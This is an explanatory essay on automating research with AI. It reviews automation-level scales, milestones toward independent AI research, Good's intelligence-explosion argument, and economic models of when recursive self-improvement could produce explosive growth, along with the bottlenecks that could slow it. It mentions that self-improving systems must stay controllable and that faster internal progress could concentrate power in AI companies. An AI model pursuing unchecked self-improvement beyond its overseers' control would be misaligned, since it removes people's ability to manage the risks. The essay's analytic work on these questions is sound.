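# Automating scientific research with AI: the evidence, the forecasts, and who would own and govern the result

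## What automating research would mean

Research automation means using artificial intelligence (AI) for research tasks that people did before. These tasks range from finding a bug in an analysis script to choosing which question to study next. Research is fully automated when no step needs a person. No field of science is fully automated today, but the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already use those models in their own research, and some of them say they aim to build an automated researcher.

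Automating research matters because research produces new drugs, crop varieties, chips and materials, and economists trace most of the long-run rise in living standards to better technology. If machines could supply research effort the way engines supply mechanical power, technology might improve much faster than it has, and somebody would own the machines doing the research.

Most current hopes for automating research rest on agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Agents need compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, run them and test research ideas.

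### Research as a chain of work

Economists who study automation usually begin with a list of the tasks in a job. The standard American list is O\*NET, a government database of about 1,000 occupations. It is a poor guide to AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of making better AI models, chips and training methods. One task listed for the closest occupation is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an engineer does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, offers a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six phases. Envisioning's entry on the scheme gives the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

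A small hypothetical study shows what each phase involves. Two researchers wonder whether a language model, a program trained on text to predict the next word, learns arithmetic better if it sees easy problems before hard ones.

They decide to use a week of compute on this question rather than on any of the dozen others they have. They design a comparison in which some copies of the model get the problems in order of difficulty and others get the same problems shuffled. Each copy's score will be the share of 1,000 new problems it answers correctly. They plan five training runs of each kind, so that they don't mistake one lucky run for an effect. Then they build the experiment by writing code to generate the problems, train the model and score it. They run the ten training jobs and restart one that crashes overnight. When they analyse the results, the sorted copies average 71% and the shuffled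 ones 68%, but scores within each group vary by more than that, so the gap may be chance. They communicate this to their colleagues in a short memo, which informs the next decision about whether to repeat the test on a larger model or drop the idea.

In earlier interviews by Epoch AI, eight AI researchers described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which ideas come quickly and implementation is slow. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the same work by job. Research scientists mostly form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and allocate compute, while research engineers mostly write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets. The report adds that a real organisation also has to raise money, hire people,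 and buy and manage hardware, none of which appears in the imaginary study.

### Help with a task, a whole task, a whole project

AI can enter this chain in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can help with a task, for example by suggesting some of the lines as a researcher writes the training script. It can do the whole task, writing a working script from the researcher's description. Or it can do the whole project, starting from a question such as whether the order of the problems matters and returning a tested answer.

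Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The table gives these automation levels, AL0 to AL5, with the training script as an example.

| Level | What AI does | The training script |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Adds nothing | The researcher writes it alone |
| AL1 | Helps now and then with a lookup, a brainstorm or polishing; the work itself does not change | The researcher asks for the name of a function |
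| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task; the person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts one part and the researcher checks each line |
| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI writes each file in turn and the researcher fits them together |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | AI writes and tests the script; the researcher returns it once, then accepts it |
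| AL5 | Does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement | The script goes into use without anyone reading it |

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective". The list also describes research as people do it now. Some of its tasks may disappear, since AI systems might not need memos to share their findings, and future systems may make progress in ways very different from a human laboratory's. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) describes another scale, from researchers in China, that runs from Level 1 to Level 5. It grades whole AI systems by their capacity to improve themselves, so its Level 4 is not equivalent to AL4.

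High ratings on single tasks do not mean that AI can automate a whole project. Suppose an AI system completes each of the six phases correctly nine times in ten, and nobody catches its mistakes. If the errors are independent, the whole study would be correct only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). That rate would be higher if the system noticed and repaired its own errors, and lower if it built confidently on an early mistake. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) also distinguishes single tasks from whole projects. It reports that AI could already do relevant software engineering, create datasets and optimise a defined measure, but that carrying out a research project from end to end remained an obvious gap.

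In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, proposes testing whether AI can work independently or only help by imagining the people removed. Cotra gives the example of farming, where losing every tractor and harvester would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but losing every farmer would cut them by 100%, because the machines would stand idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. So evidence that AI contributes a great deal to research, even most of the output, does not establish that it could continue alone.

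Cotra defines three milestones in automating research. At "adequacy", AI systems can make some progress without people, however slowly. At "parity", removing the AI would slow a field more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner now holds a computer back. Cotra sets the threshold for full automation of AI R&D somewhat beyond parity, at the point where the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. In April 2026 Cotra thought that agents left to themselves would probably get stuck within weeks. Cotra added that adequacy might already have arrived unnoticed, because no company would hand over its research as soon as AI could barely manage it.

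### Four claims, four kinds of evidence

People often conflate four claims about automated research: AI speeds up research tasks, it speeds up research as a whole, faster research transforms the economy, and whoever owns the systems gains control of the new capacity. A person can accept one claim and doubt the next, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

Whether AI speeds up tasks is the easiest question to answer, because researchers can give people the same work with and without AI and compare the time taken and the quality of the result.

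Research as a whole is harder, because tasks are only part of it. If building the code takes half the time of the arithmetic study and AI makes that part ten times as fast, the study finishes only about 1.8 times as fast, since the training runs take as long as before. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* counts AI as accelerating research labour fivefold when it is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster. It cautions that AI progress need not then be five times faster, because labour is only one input. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several measures, including the share of AI R&D that AI itself performs. A rise in that share would not by itself show how much sooner results arrive.

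The economic claim needs evidence from outside the laboratory about investment, adoption and output. A better battery chemistry does nothing for drivers until someone builds the plants to make the batteries, and much of what people pay for, such as childcare or haircuts, depends little on the latest research.

Who would control automated research depends on firms, law and politics, so we can't determine it from an AI system's test score. Toner and colleagues describe how faster research might concentrate power. If progress accelerates inside AI companies, the gap between their internal systems and publicly available ones may widen, making it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks. But rivals may copy an advance, competition may pass the gains on to customers, and governments may set conditions. Ownership can also be separate from control, as when a small shareholder collects dividends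 from a company without directing it.

### From Good's argument to language-model agents

The best-known argument for a dramatic outcome comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In the mid-1960s he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded, in a passage that Toner and colleagues quote, that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017)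 takes up the "last invention" line in an economic treatment of the idea.

Good's argument is weakest in claiming that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that designs a better successor starts one only if each round of improvement makes the next easier by more than the problems get harder, a condition economists have since expressed in equations. Good also assumes the hardest part by defining the machine as already better than people at everything.

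Early working programs handled narrow tasks. DENDRAL, which began at Stanford University in the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. BACON recovered known physical laws from tables of data that people had prepared, including Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) places such systems at the start of a long effort in which AI could help only with specific parts of science.

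EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed from the late 1970s, was more ambitious. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics by following rules of thumb about which ideas looked promising. EURISKO could also revise its rules of thumb, including those that governed how it made revisions, making it an early attempt at a program that improves its own methods. In its most famous success, Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a national war game tournament in 1981. He gave himself roughly 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. In Cotra's terms, the program was a strong complement to a person but nowhere near adequacy.

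In 2009, Ross King and colleagues reported that their robot scientist, Adam, had carried out a full cycle of experimental research in a physical laboratory. It had formed hypotheses about which yeast genes code for particular enzymes, chosen experiments to test them, grown the yeast strains with robotic equipment and interpreted the measurements. The team then confirmed some of Adam's conclusions by hand. Adam was independent only within narrow limits, because people had picked the problem, encoded the background biology and built a machine that could do one family of experiments.

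Language models broadened what a single system could attempt, because the same model can read papers, write code and draft text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) relays Anthropic's account of how AI development changed: before 2023 people wrote all the code, then chatbots assisted them, then agents wrote code on their own, and now agents delegate work to other agents. Systems such as Yamada and colleagues' AI Scientist link the steps of research into one process, from an idea to a finished paper.

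### Why research on AI comes first in the argument

AI research is a small part of science, but it gets most of the attention in this debate, for two reasons. The first is feedback, because a better AI model, unlike a better drug, may help to build its successor. In the full version of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and creates a better one, which creates a better one again (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop could run either through a single program rewriting its own code or through a whole organisation of agents, people, automated tests and computers. In both cases, the gains from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next, so an AI model that helps with research is not yet proof of a sustained loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that recursive self-improvement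 has not arrived and is not inevitable, though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Toner and colleagues report that observers disagree about how to interpret the current use of AI. Some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop. Others think that using AI tools in a process that people direct is more like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers far more productive without setting off an intelligence explosion.

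The other reason is that nearly all of a study like the one on arithmetic happens on a computer, where an agent can write the code, start the experiment and read the result without anyone touching equipment. Many results come back within hours, with a score that shows whether the change helped. Toner and colleagues add that AI companies' staff know their models' strengths and weaknesses, and that the people who build the models naturally adapt them to their own work. But AI R&D also depends on hardware. Large experiments tie up costly chips, and better chips have to be made in factories. Cotra treats the production of AI, including chip plants and power stations, as a separate thing to automate, with its own three milestones.

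In other sciences, the "run" phase often happens outside the computer. A chemist has to make the compound, and a biologist has to wait for the cells to grow. Robots can take over some of this, as Adam did. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) survey systems across many fields that connect reading, hypotheses, experiments and analysis in a single loop. They still expect people to remain central to framing problems, judging results and taking responsibility for them. A robot laboratory also needs the right instruments and samples, and each new kind of experiment may require new equipment.

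Clinical research is slower still. A trial testing whether a cancer drug raises five-year survival has to follow patients for five years, however quickly AI designed the molecule. Doctors must recruit consenting volunteers, and regulators must judge whether the evidence justifies the risk. AI could still shorten the process by choosing better drug candidates, so that fewer trials fail, or by finding an early measurement that reliably predicts the later outcome. But to show that the measurement does predict it, researchers would need data from patients who had already been followed for years.

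## When automated research would speed up growth

Good's intelligence explosion happens only if AI systems get better at research faster than the problems get harder. Economists can put both effects into one short equation. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that S doubles when the same chips do twice as much useful work. Then

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is how fast S rises. Beta (β) measures diminishing returns, or how much more effort each advance takes than the last. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). As S rises, the growth rate falls if β is above zero, stays constant if β is zero, and rises if β is below zero. The table starts each case at S = 1.

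| β | Time each doubling takes | S at time 1 | S at time 1.9 | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twice as long as the one before | 2 | 2.9 | S rises in a straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | 2.25 | 3.8 | S curves upward, but its growth rate keeps falling |
| 0 | Equally long | 2.7 | 6.7 | S grows exponentially |
| −0.5 | 0.7 times as long | 4 | 400 | S becomes infinite at time 2 |

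In the row where β is 1, the system improves itself forever, but its growth rate falls towards zero. A feedback loop therefore does not necessarily produce an explosion.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts Ray Solomonoff's 1985 toy example of the explosive case. AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. They take two years to double computer speed the first time, after which they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The example works only because no doubling is harder than the one before. Ord points out that real chipmakers have needed ever more labour and capital to keep up the pace.

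### Ideas get harder to find

The equation so far leaves out who does the research. A fuller version, which economists call an idea production function, adds research effort, R:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. The standard form raises R to a power, λ (lambda), which is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The calculations below use λ = 1 unless noted otherwise.

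The growth rate of S is now R divided by S^β. For that rate to stay constant, research effort has to grow β times as fast as S. Economists can therefore roughly measure β by dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of whatever the research improves.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison across industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over some 43 years is about 7% a year, while a doubling every two years is about 35% a year, so β for chips is about 0.2. For productivity in the whole economy, meaning the output from a given amount of labour and capital, the paper's estimate of β is about 3.1.

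Those two numbers imply that each doubling of chip density raises the research effort needed to keep growth at the same rate by about 15%, while each doubling of economy-wide productivity raises it more than eightfold.

Software is harder to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports its results as a "return to research", λ/β, which equals 1/β when λ is 1. For Stockfish, a chess program with a long public record of improvements, the paper found a return of 0.825, or a β of about 1.2. Its estimates for computer vision ranged from 0.82 to 2.42, which puts β between 1.2 and 0.4, and the ranges for some other fields were even wider.

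β is hard to estimate partly because it's unclear whose work to count. The effort behind better chess programs could mean the few people who work on the leading ones, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the small group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so the choice changes the estimate of β a great deal. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they couldn't assemble one series for the research behind them. More worrying, Erdil and colleagues report that in many datasets, no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

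### When output can buy more workers

Economists had a reason to expect accelerating growth long before language models. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from the point that if a firm doubles its workers, machines and land, it can at least double its output by doing the same things twice. But two factories can use the same design as easily as one can. So an economy that doubles its workers, machines and stock of ideas more than doubles its output, which economists call increasing returns. If people then spend the extra output on more of every input, growth can accelerate.

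For most of history, extra output did lead to extra workers. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, some of which produced more food. Michael Kremer found in 1993, as Ord recounts, that over the last million years the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population.

That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. People can still accumulate machines, but each extra machine adds less to output when there is nobody new to operate it. With β at 3.1, a research workforce that grows by 1% a year can sustain productivity growth of only about 0.3% a year. Rich countries have exceeded that rate largely by moving a growing share of their workers into research, which they can't do indefinitely.

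AI could repair the loop, since people can pay for more AI workers as they do for more machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the economics of the idea to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation would make growth accelerate. Tom Davidson developed the argument in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the objections in 2023 and judged explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, though they thought high confidence was unwarranted.

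In their survey of these models, Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production from automating research. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth, but might not be enough to cause it unless production were also automated.

### The condition for an explosion

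Improvements in training methods, chips and farming don't get harder to find at the same rate, and these differences matter to AI developers. Most of the older models treat technology as one thing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models several research fields at once, with two feedback loops between them.

In the technological loop, research on software and chips creates more AI labour, and AI labour does more research on software and chips. In the economic loop, AI labour and better technology raise output, and people spend some of that output on more chips and more research. Growth is explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, when

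fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

The symbols stand for these quantities:

- fY is the share of the tasks in producing goods and services that AI does.
- fS, fH and fA are the shares of research tasks that AI does in software, in hardware, and in general technology (everything else that raises productivity).
- βS, βH and βA measure diminishing returns in those three fields.
- α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, which makes 1−α the labour share, the part that workers receive.

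To see where the terms come from, suppose the amount of AI labour in the world rises by 10%. AI does a fraction fS of software research, so effort there rises by fS × 10%. Dividing that by βS, which accounts for diminishing returns, gives a software improvement of fS/βS × 10%. Better software produces more AI labour from the same chips. Hardware research works the same way and adds fH/βH × 10% to AI labour.

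The other two terms work through people's spending. AI labour in production raises output, which pays for more chips, and once investment has caught up this returns fY × 10%. General research raises productivity by fA/βA × 10%. This gain is multiplied by 1/(1−α), because a more productive economy also builds more capital, which raises output again. If the four amounts add up to more than the original 10%, each round is larger than the one before and growth accelerates. If they add up to less, the effect dies away.

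If βS = 1, βH = 0.2, βA = 3.1 and the labour share is 0.6, fully automating production would add 1 to the sum, software research 1, hardware research 5 and general research 0.54. Dividing 1 by the relevant total gives the share of tasks that AI would have to do.

| Where AI does the tasks | Calculation | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Production and all research | 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 ÷ (1 + 5) | 17% |
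| Hardware research only | 1 ÷ 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 ÷ 1 | More than 100% |

The older results reappear as special cases. If AI did all production and no research, the sum would be exactly 1, and growth would be steady but much faster than today's. If AI did only general research, and all of it, the sum would be 0.54, well below the level needed for explosive growth. This fits Trammell and Korinek's view that automating research may not be enough on its own.

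The thresholds of 13% and 17% are low mostly because chip density has historically responded so well to extra research, which is why hardware supplies 5 of the 7.54 in the first row. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with a βH of 1, the 13% threshold would rise to 28%. The calculation also assumes that AI's work can make up for scarce human work. Weak links, which are tasks that nothing else can replace, would raise the thresholds. An economy just over the threshold would change gradually. At 14% automation everywhere, each round would be only about 6% larger than the last, and a round that involves designing chips and building factories can take years.

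### Why software alone sits on the edge

A software-only explosion, which happens on a fixed stock of chips, could move fastest because nobody has to build anything. It is also the most uncertain version, given the available estimates. When AI does all software research, research effort rises in proportion to S. Replacing R with S in the idea production function gives dS/dt = S^(2−β), so growth is explosive when β is below 1, exponential when β is 1, and slower than exponential when β is above 1. The usual round estimate of βS, the value of β for software, is 1, which is the boundary between explosive and slower-than-exponential growth.

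Cunningham and colleagues arrive at the same figure from recent data on AI companies. They use one estimate that training efficiency triples each year, meaning that a model of given ability needs a third as much compute to train as it did the year before. They estimate that research inputs, both staff and compute for experiments, have also roughly tripled each year, which gives a β of 1. But other estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that efficiency across all parts of training grows tenfold a year, which would lower β to about 0.48 if research inputs still tripled.

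The next table repeats the calculation with four values of βS and leaves everything else alone.

| Source of the estimate | βS | Software research only | Software and hardware research | Production and all research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 1.21 | Full automation falls short | 17% | 14% |
| Efficiency triples each year | 1 | Full automation gives steady growth | 17% | 13% |
| Efficiency rises tenfold each year | 0.48 | 48% | 14% | 12% |
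| Top of the range for computer vision | 0.41 | 41% | 13% | 11% |

The disputed value of βS determines whether software research can explode by itself, but it hardly matters once AI also does a fair share of the work on chips. Anyone who doubts a software-only explosion because of the chess result still has to explain why hardware wouldn't make up the difference. If AI did all software research and βS were 1.21, it would need to do less than 3% of the tasks everywhere else to push the sum past 1.

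Those who have reviewed this evidence mostly agree that it is thin, but they differ on how to act on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the findings of Erdil and colleagues inconclusive but treats a software explosion as plausible enough to prepare for. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but says it suggests that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

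Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is strong enough today, before AI does a large share of research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. On past trends, making training about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by 6.5 points. With a return to research of 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

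To estimate how close AI companies are to the 15% threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point would be even lower. They also expect each point to add more as models improve, so a loop that is too weak now could reach the threshold later.

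### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues simulate how quickly an explosion could unfold. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and the other settings follow recent trends in AI progress. The model reaches a singularity, where its growth curve becomes vertical, within six years. Using the earlier round numbers, the sum is 1 for software plus 0.33 for everything else, and hardware research provides 0.25 of that 0.33. The 5% matters because software alone would only bring the sum exactly to the threshold for an explosion.

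The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so its six-year figure does not forecast when an explosion will come. It does not cover a company that automates only most of that research, and it extends trends in chips and algorithms far beyond the observed range. Davidson and colleagues tested for bottlenecks and found that these don't overturn the result, provided that AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

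Ord has a more basic objection to taking the singularity literally. Equations like the ones above let improvement feed back at every instant, but a real AI company has to design, train and test a model before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 2 and gains the square of its current capability per six months. If the gains feed back continuously, capability becomes infinite after three months. If each gain instead arrives in a single step at the end of six months, capability goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two years, more than 3 million, but it never becomes infinite.

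Ord proves that a singularity in this stepwise setting requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Because training runs can't become instantaneous, Ord expects explosive growth without a singularity to be the normal case. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because a millionfold gain in two years would still be an upheaval, and Ord doubts that people who use the continuous models expect a real infinity.

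Ord also suggests that these models may understate the change. In Davidson and colleagues' model, S measures how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply, so the explosion consists of more and more AI researchers of the same quality. Real AI companies could also make the researchers smarter, and would presumably choose the mix of quantity and quality that brought the fastest progress.

### How fast research effort could grow

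A field can speed up enormously without meeting the condition for an explosion if enough new effort comes from outside it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argue this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do is growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of running them grows tenfold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They argue that once AI contributes as much as people do, total effort would grow far faster, and the world might see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less.

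The idea production function shows how much research effort that would take. If human effort grows by 4% a year, it rises about 50-fold in a century. Making the same progress in ten years means going ten times as fast, which requires ten times the effort at every stage, so effort must reach 500 times its starting level by the end of the decade. AI research effort growing 25-fold a year would get there in under two years. Even if crowding were so severe that doubling the number of researchers sped up progress by only about 40% (a λ of 0.5), effort would have to rise 5,000-fold, which would take under three years at the same growth rate.

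With growth that fast, the value of β matters much less than whether the extra effort counts as research. The 25-fold figure measures how much AI work the world could run. An AI system that can write code but can't choose a good question adds effort to one part of a project and leaves the rest to people, whose numbers grow by a few per cent a year. The estimate also assumes that companies keep adding chips and finding efficiencies at the recent pace until AI effort overtakes human effort.

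## What could hold the speed-up back

Even a 500-fold rise in research effort would do little for a project that spends most of its time waiting for something else. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 80 days of the work tenfold. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed fivefold.

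If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1−p) + p/k) times as fast. Making AI faster at the tasks it already does therefore soon stops helping much. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole becomes 3.6 times as fast. Doing that 80% a hundred times as fast would raise the total speed-up only to 4.8, while extending AI to 95% of the work at the original tenfold speed would raise it to 6.9.

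Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way. If writing code took almost no effort, researchers would probably write more of it, try ideas they used to reject as too laborious, and look for ways around slow steps such as waiting for a colleague to review a change. Such workarounds substitute one input for another, and economists measure how easily this can be done with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result.

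### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies this reasoning to whole economies. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting, and tasks like that are the weak links.

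Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for what happens when some tasks stop being scarce. If tasks that account for a share s of output become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output rises once by the factor

(1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

With s = 5% and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the factor is 1/0.95, a gain of about 5%. At σ = 0.5 the formula also matches Amdahl's limit, so freeing 80% of the work gives a factor of five. The table applies the formula to other cases.

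| What becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Tasks worth 5% of output | 1.02 times | 1.05 times | 1.17 times |
| All cognitive work, a third of output | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Tasks worth 95% of output | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The value of σ hardly matters if only software is automated, but near full automation it determines whether the economy becomes a few times larger or thousands of times larger.

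Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Estimates of σ between capital and labour are almost always below 1, and they argue that σ between tasks should be lower still, since part of the measured flexibility comes from firms automating more tasks. The history of computing also fits a low value. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share on them as they got cheaper.

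### How fast the links disappear

Automation can matter a lot even when σ is low. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculate that if machines had improved as they did but businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, because the better machines would still have been doing only the tasks machines did in 1950.

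The shares of automated tasks are the least reliable input, because they come from asking ChatGPT to list each sector's tasks and judge when machines took them over. Jones and Tonetti's main estimate is that machines improved by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did. When they assumed that tasks moved to machines only half as fast, that minimum gap fell to 0.1 points, which leaves little of the result.

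Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If the whole economy continues its historical pattern, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above where steady growth would have put them. Their January 2026 draft had 19%, so the figure is not settled. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones put growth in this second scenario at 13% by 2040.

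What separates the scenarios is how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. Call the share they take each year x. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, growth eventually explodes if

(0.5% + 1.43x) / 3% > 1

The 0.5% is how fast people get better at their own tasks, 1.43 is 1/(1−σ), and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. The threshold for x is therefore about 1.75% a year. The historical rate for private business is just under that, at 1.7%, and the rate for computers is about 4%. So although the model shows how weak links slow growth, a modest change in the speed of automation would make its growth explosive.

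Critics have focused on that speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model's structure but expects AI and robots to outdo people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires. After that, σ would no longer measure dependence on human labour, and the post predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that new ideas in the model help all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Unlike Davidson and colleagues' model, the model also has no separate feedback loop for AI research.

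These criticisms show that the slow scenario depends on an extrapolation, but they don't provide a measured speed to replace it. The extrapolation rests on a long record. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and electrification, antibiotics and the internet didn't change that trend for long, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The critics' case depends on AI being different from those technologies because it could learn almost any task instead of a particular few.

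### Weak links inside research

Research has its own bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If σ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the formula above gives a factor of 1.5. The laboratory can also spend its old machine budget on people, which gives it 1.5 times as many people, so research goes 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, research goes only 1.44 times as fast.

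Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. If infinitely capable AI did a quarter of that work, research could go four times as fast, and if it did 90%, research could go 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do about half of the research tasks people do now, however capable it was.

Benjamin Jones bases σ = 0.5 partly on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median field was near that value. But that study measured how human teammates' contributions combine. An AI system that can check a colleague's work thousands of times, or redo it, might substitute for people more easily than one person does for another.

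Faster research in one field also raises living standards only as far as other fields keep up, so the gains are averaged twice, within each field and then across fields. Even so, a speed-up far below tenfold would eventually matter a great deal. Over 150 years, productivity growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards about 15-fold, and growth of 2.6% multiplies them about 47-fold.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

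Compute for experiments is the most likely bottleneck in AI research. A software-only explosion would multiply the AI researchers but not the chips, so if each researcher needs chips to test ideas, most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for access.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts this into the idea production function by treating research effort as a combination of compute and cognitive labour. σ now measures how easily one can replace the other. Whether an explosion can happen with a fixed stock of chips then depends on both σ and β, the measure of diminishing returns. The table assumes that researchers working in parallel don't duplicate each other's work.

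| σ between compute and labour | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | β below 1, as in the model without experiments |
| Exactly 1 | β below labour's weight in research, so below 0.5 if labour and compute count equally |
| Below 1 | β below zero |

If β were below zero, ideas would get easier to find as a field advances, and human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, the compute objection holds almost regardless of how clever the AI researchers are.

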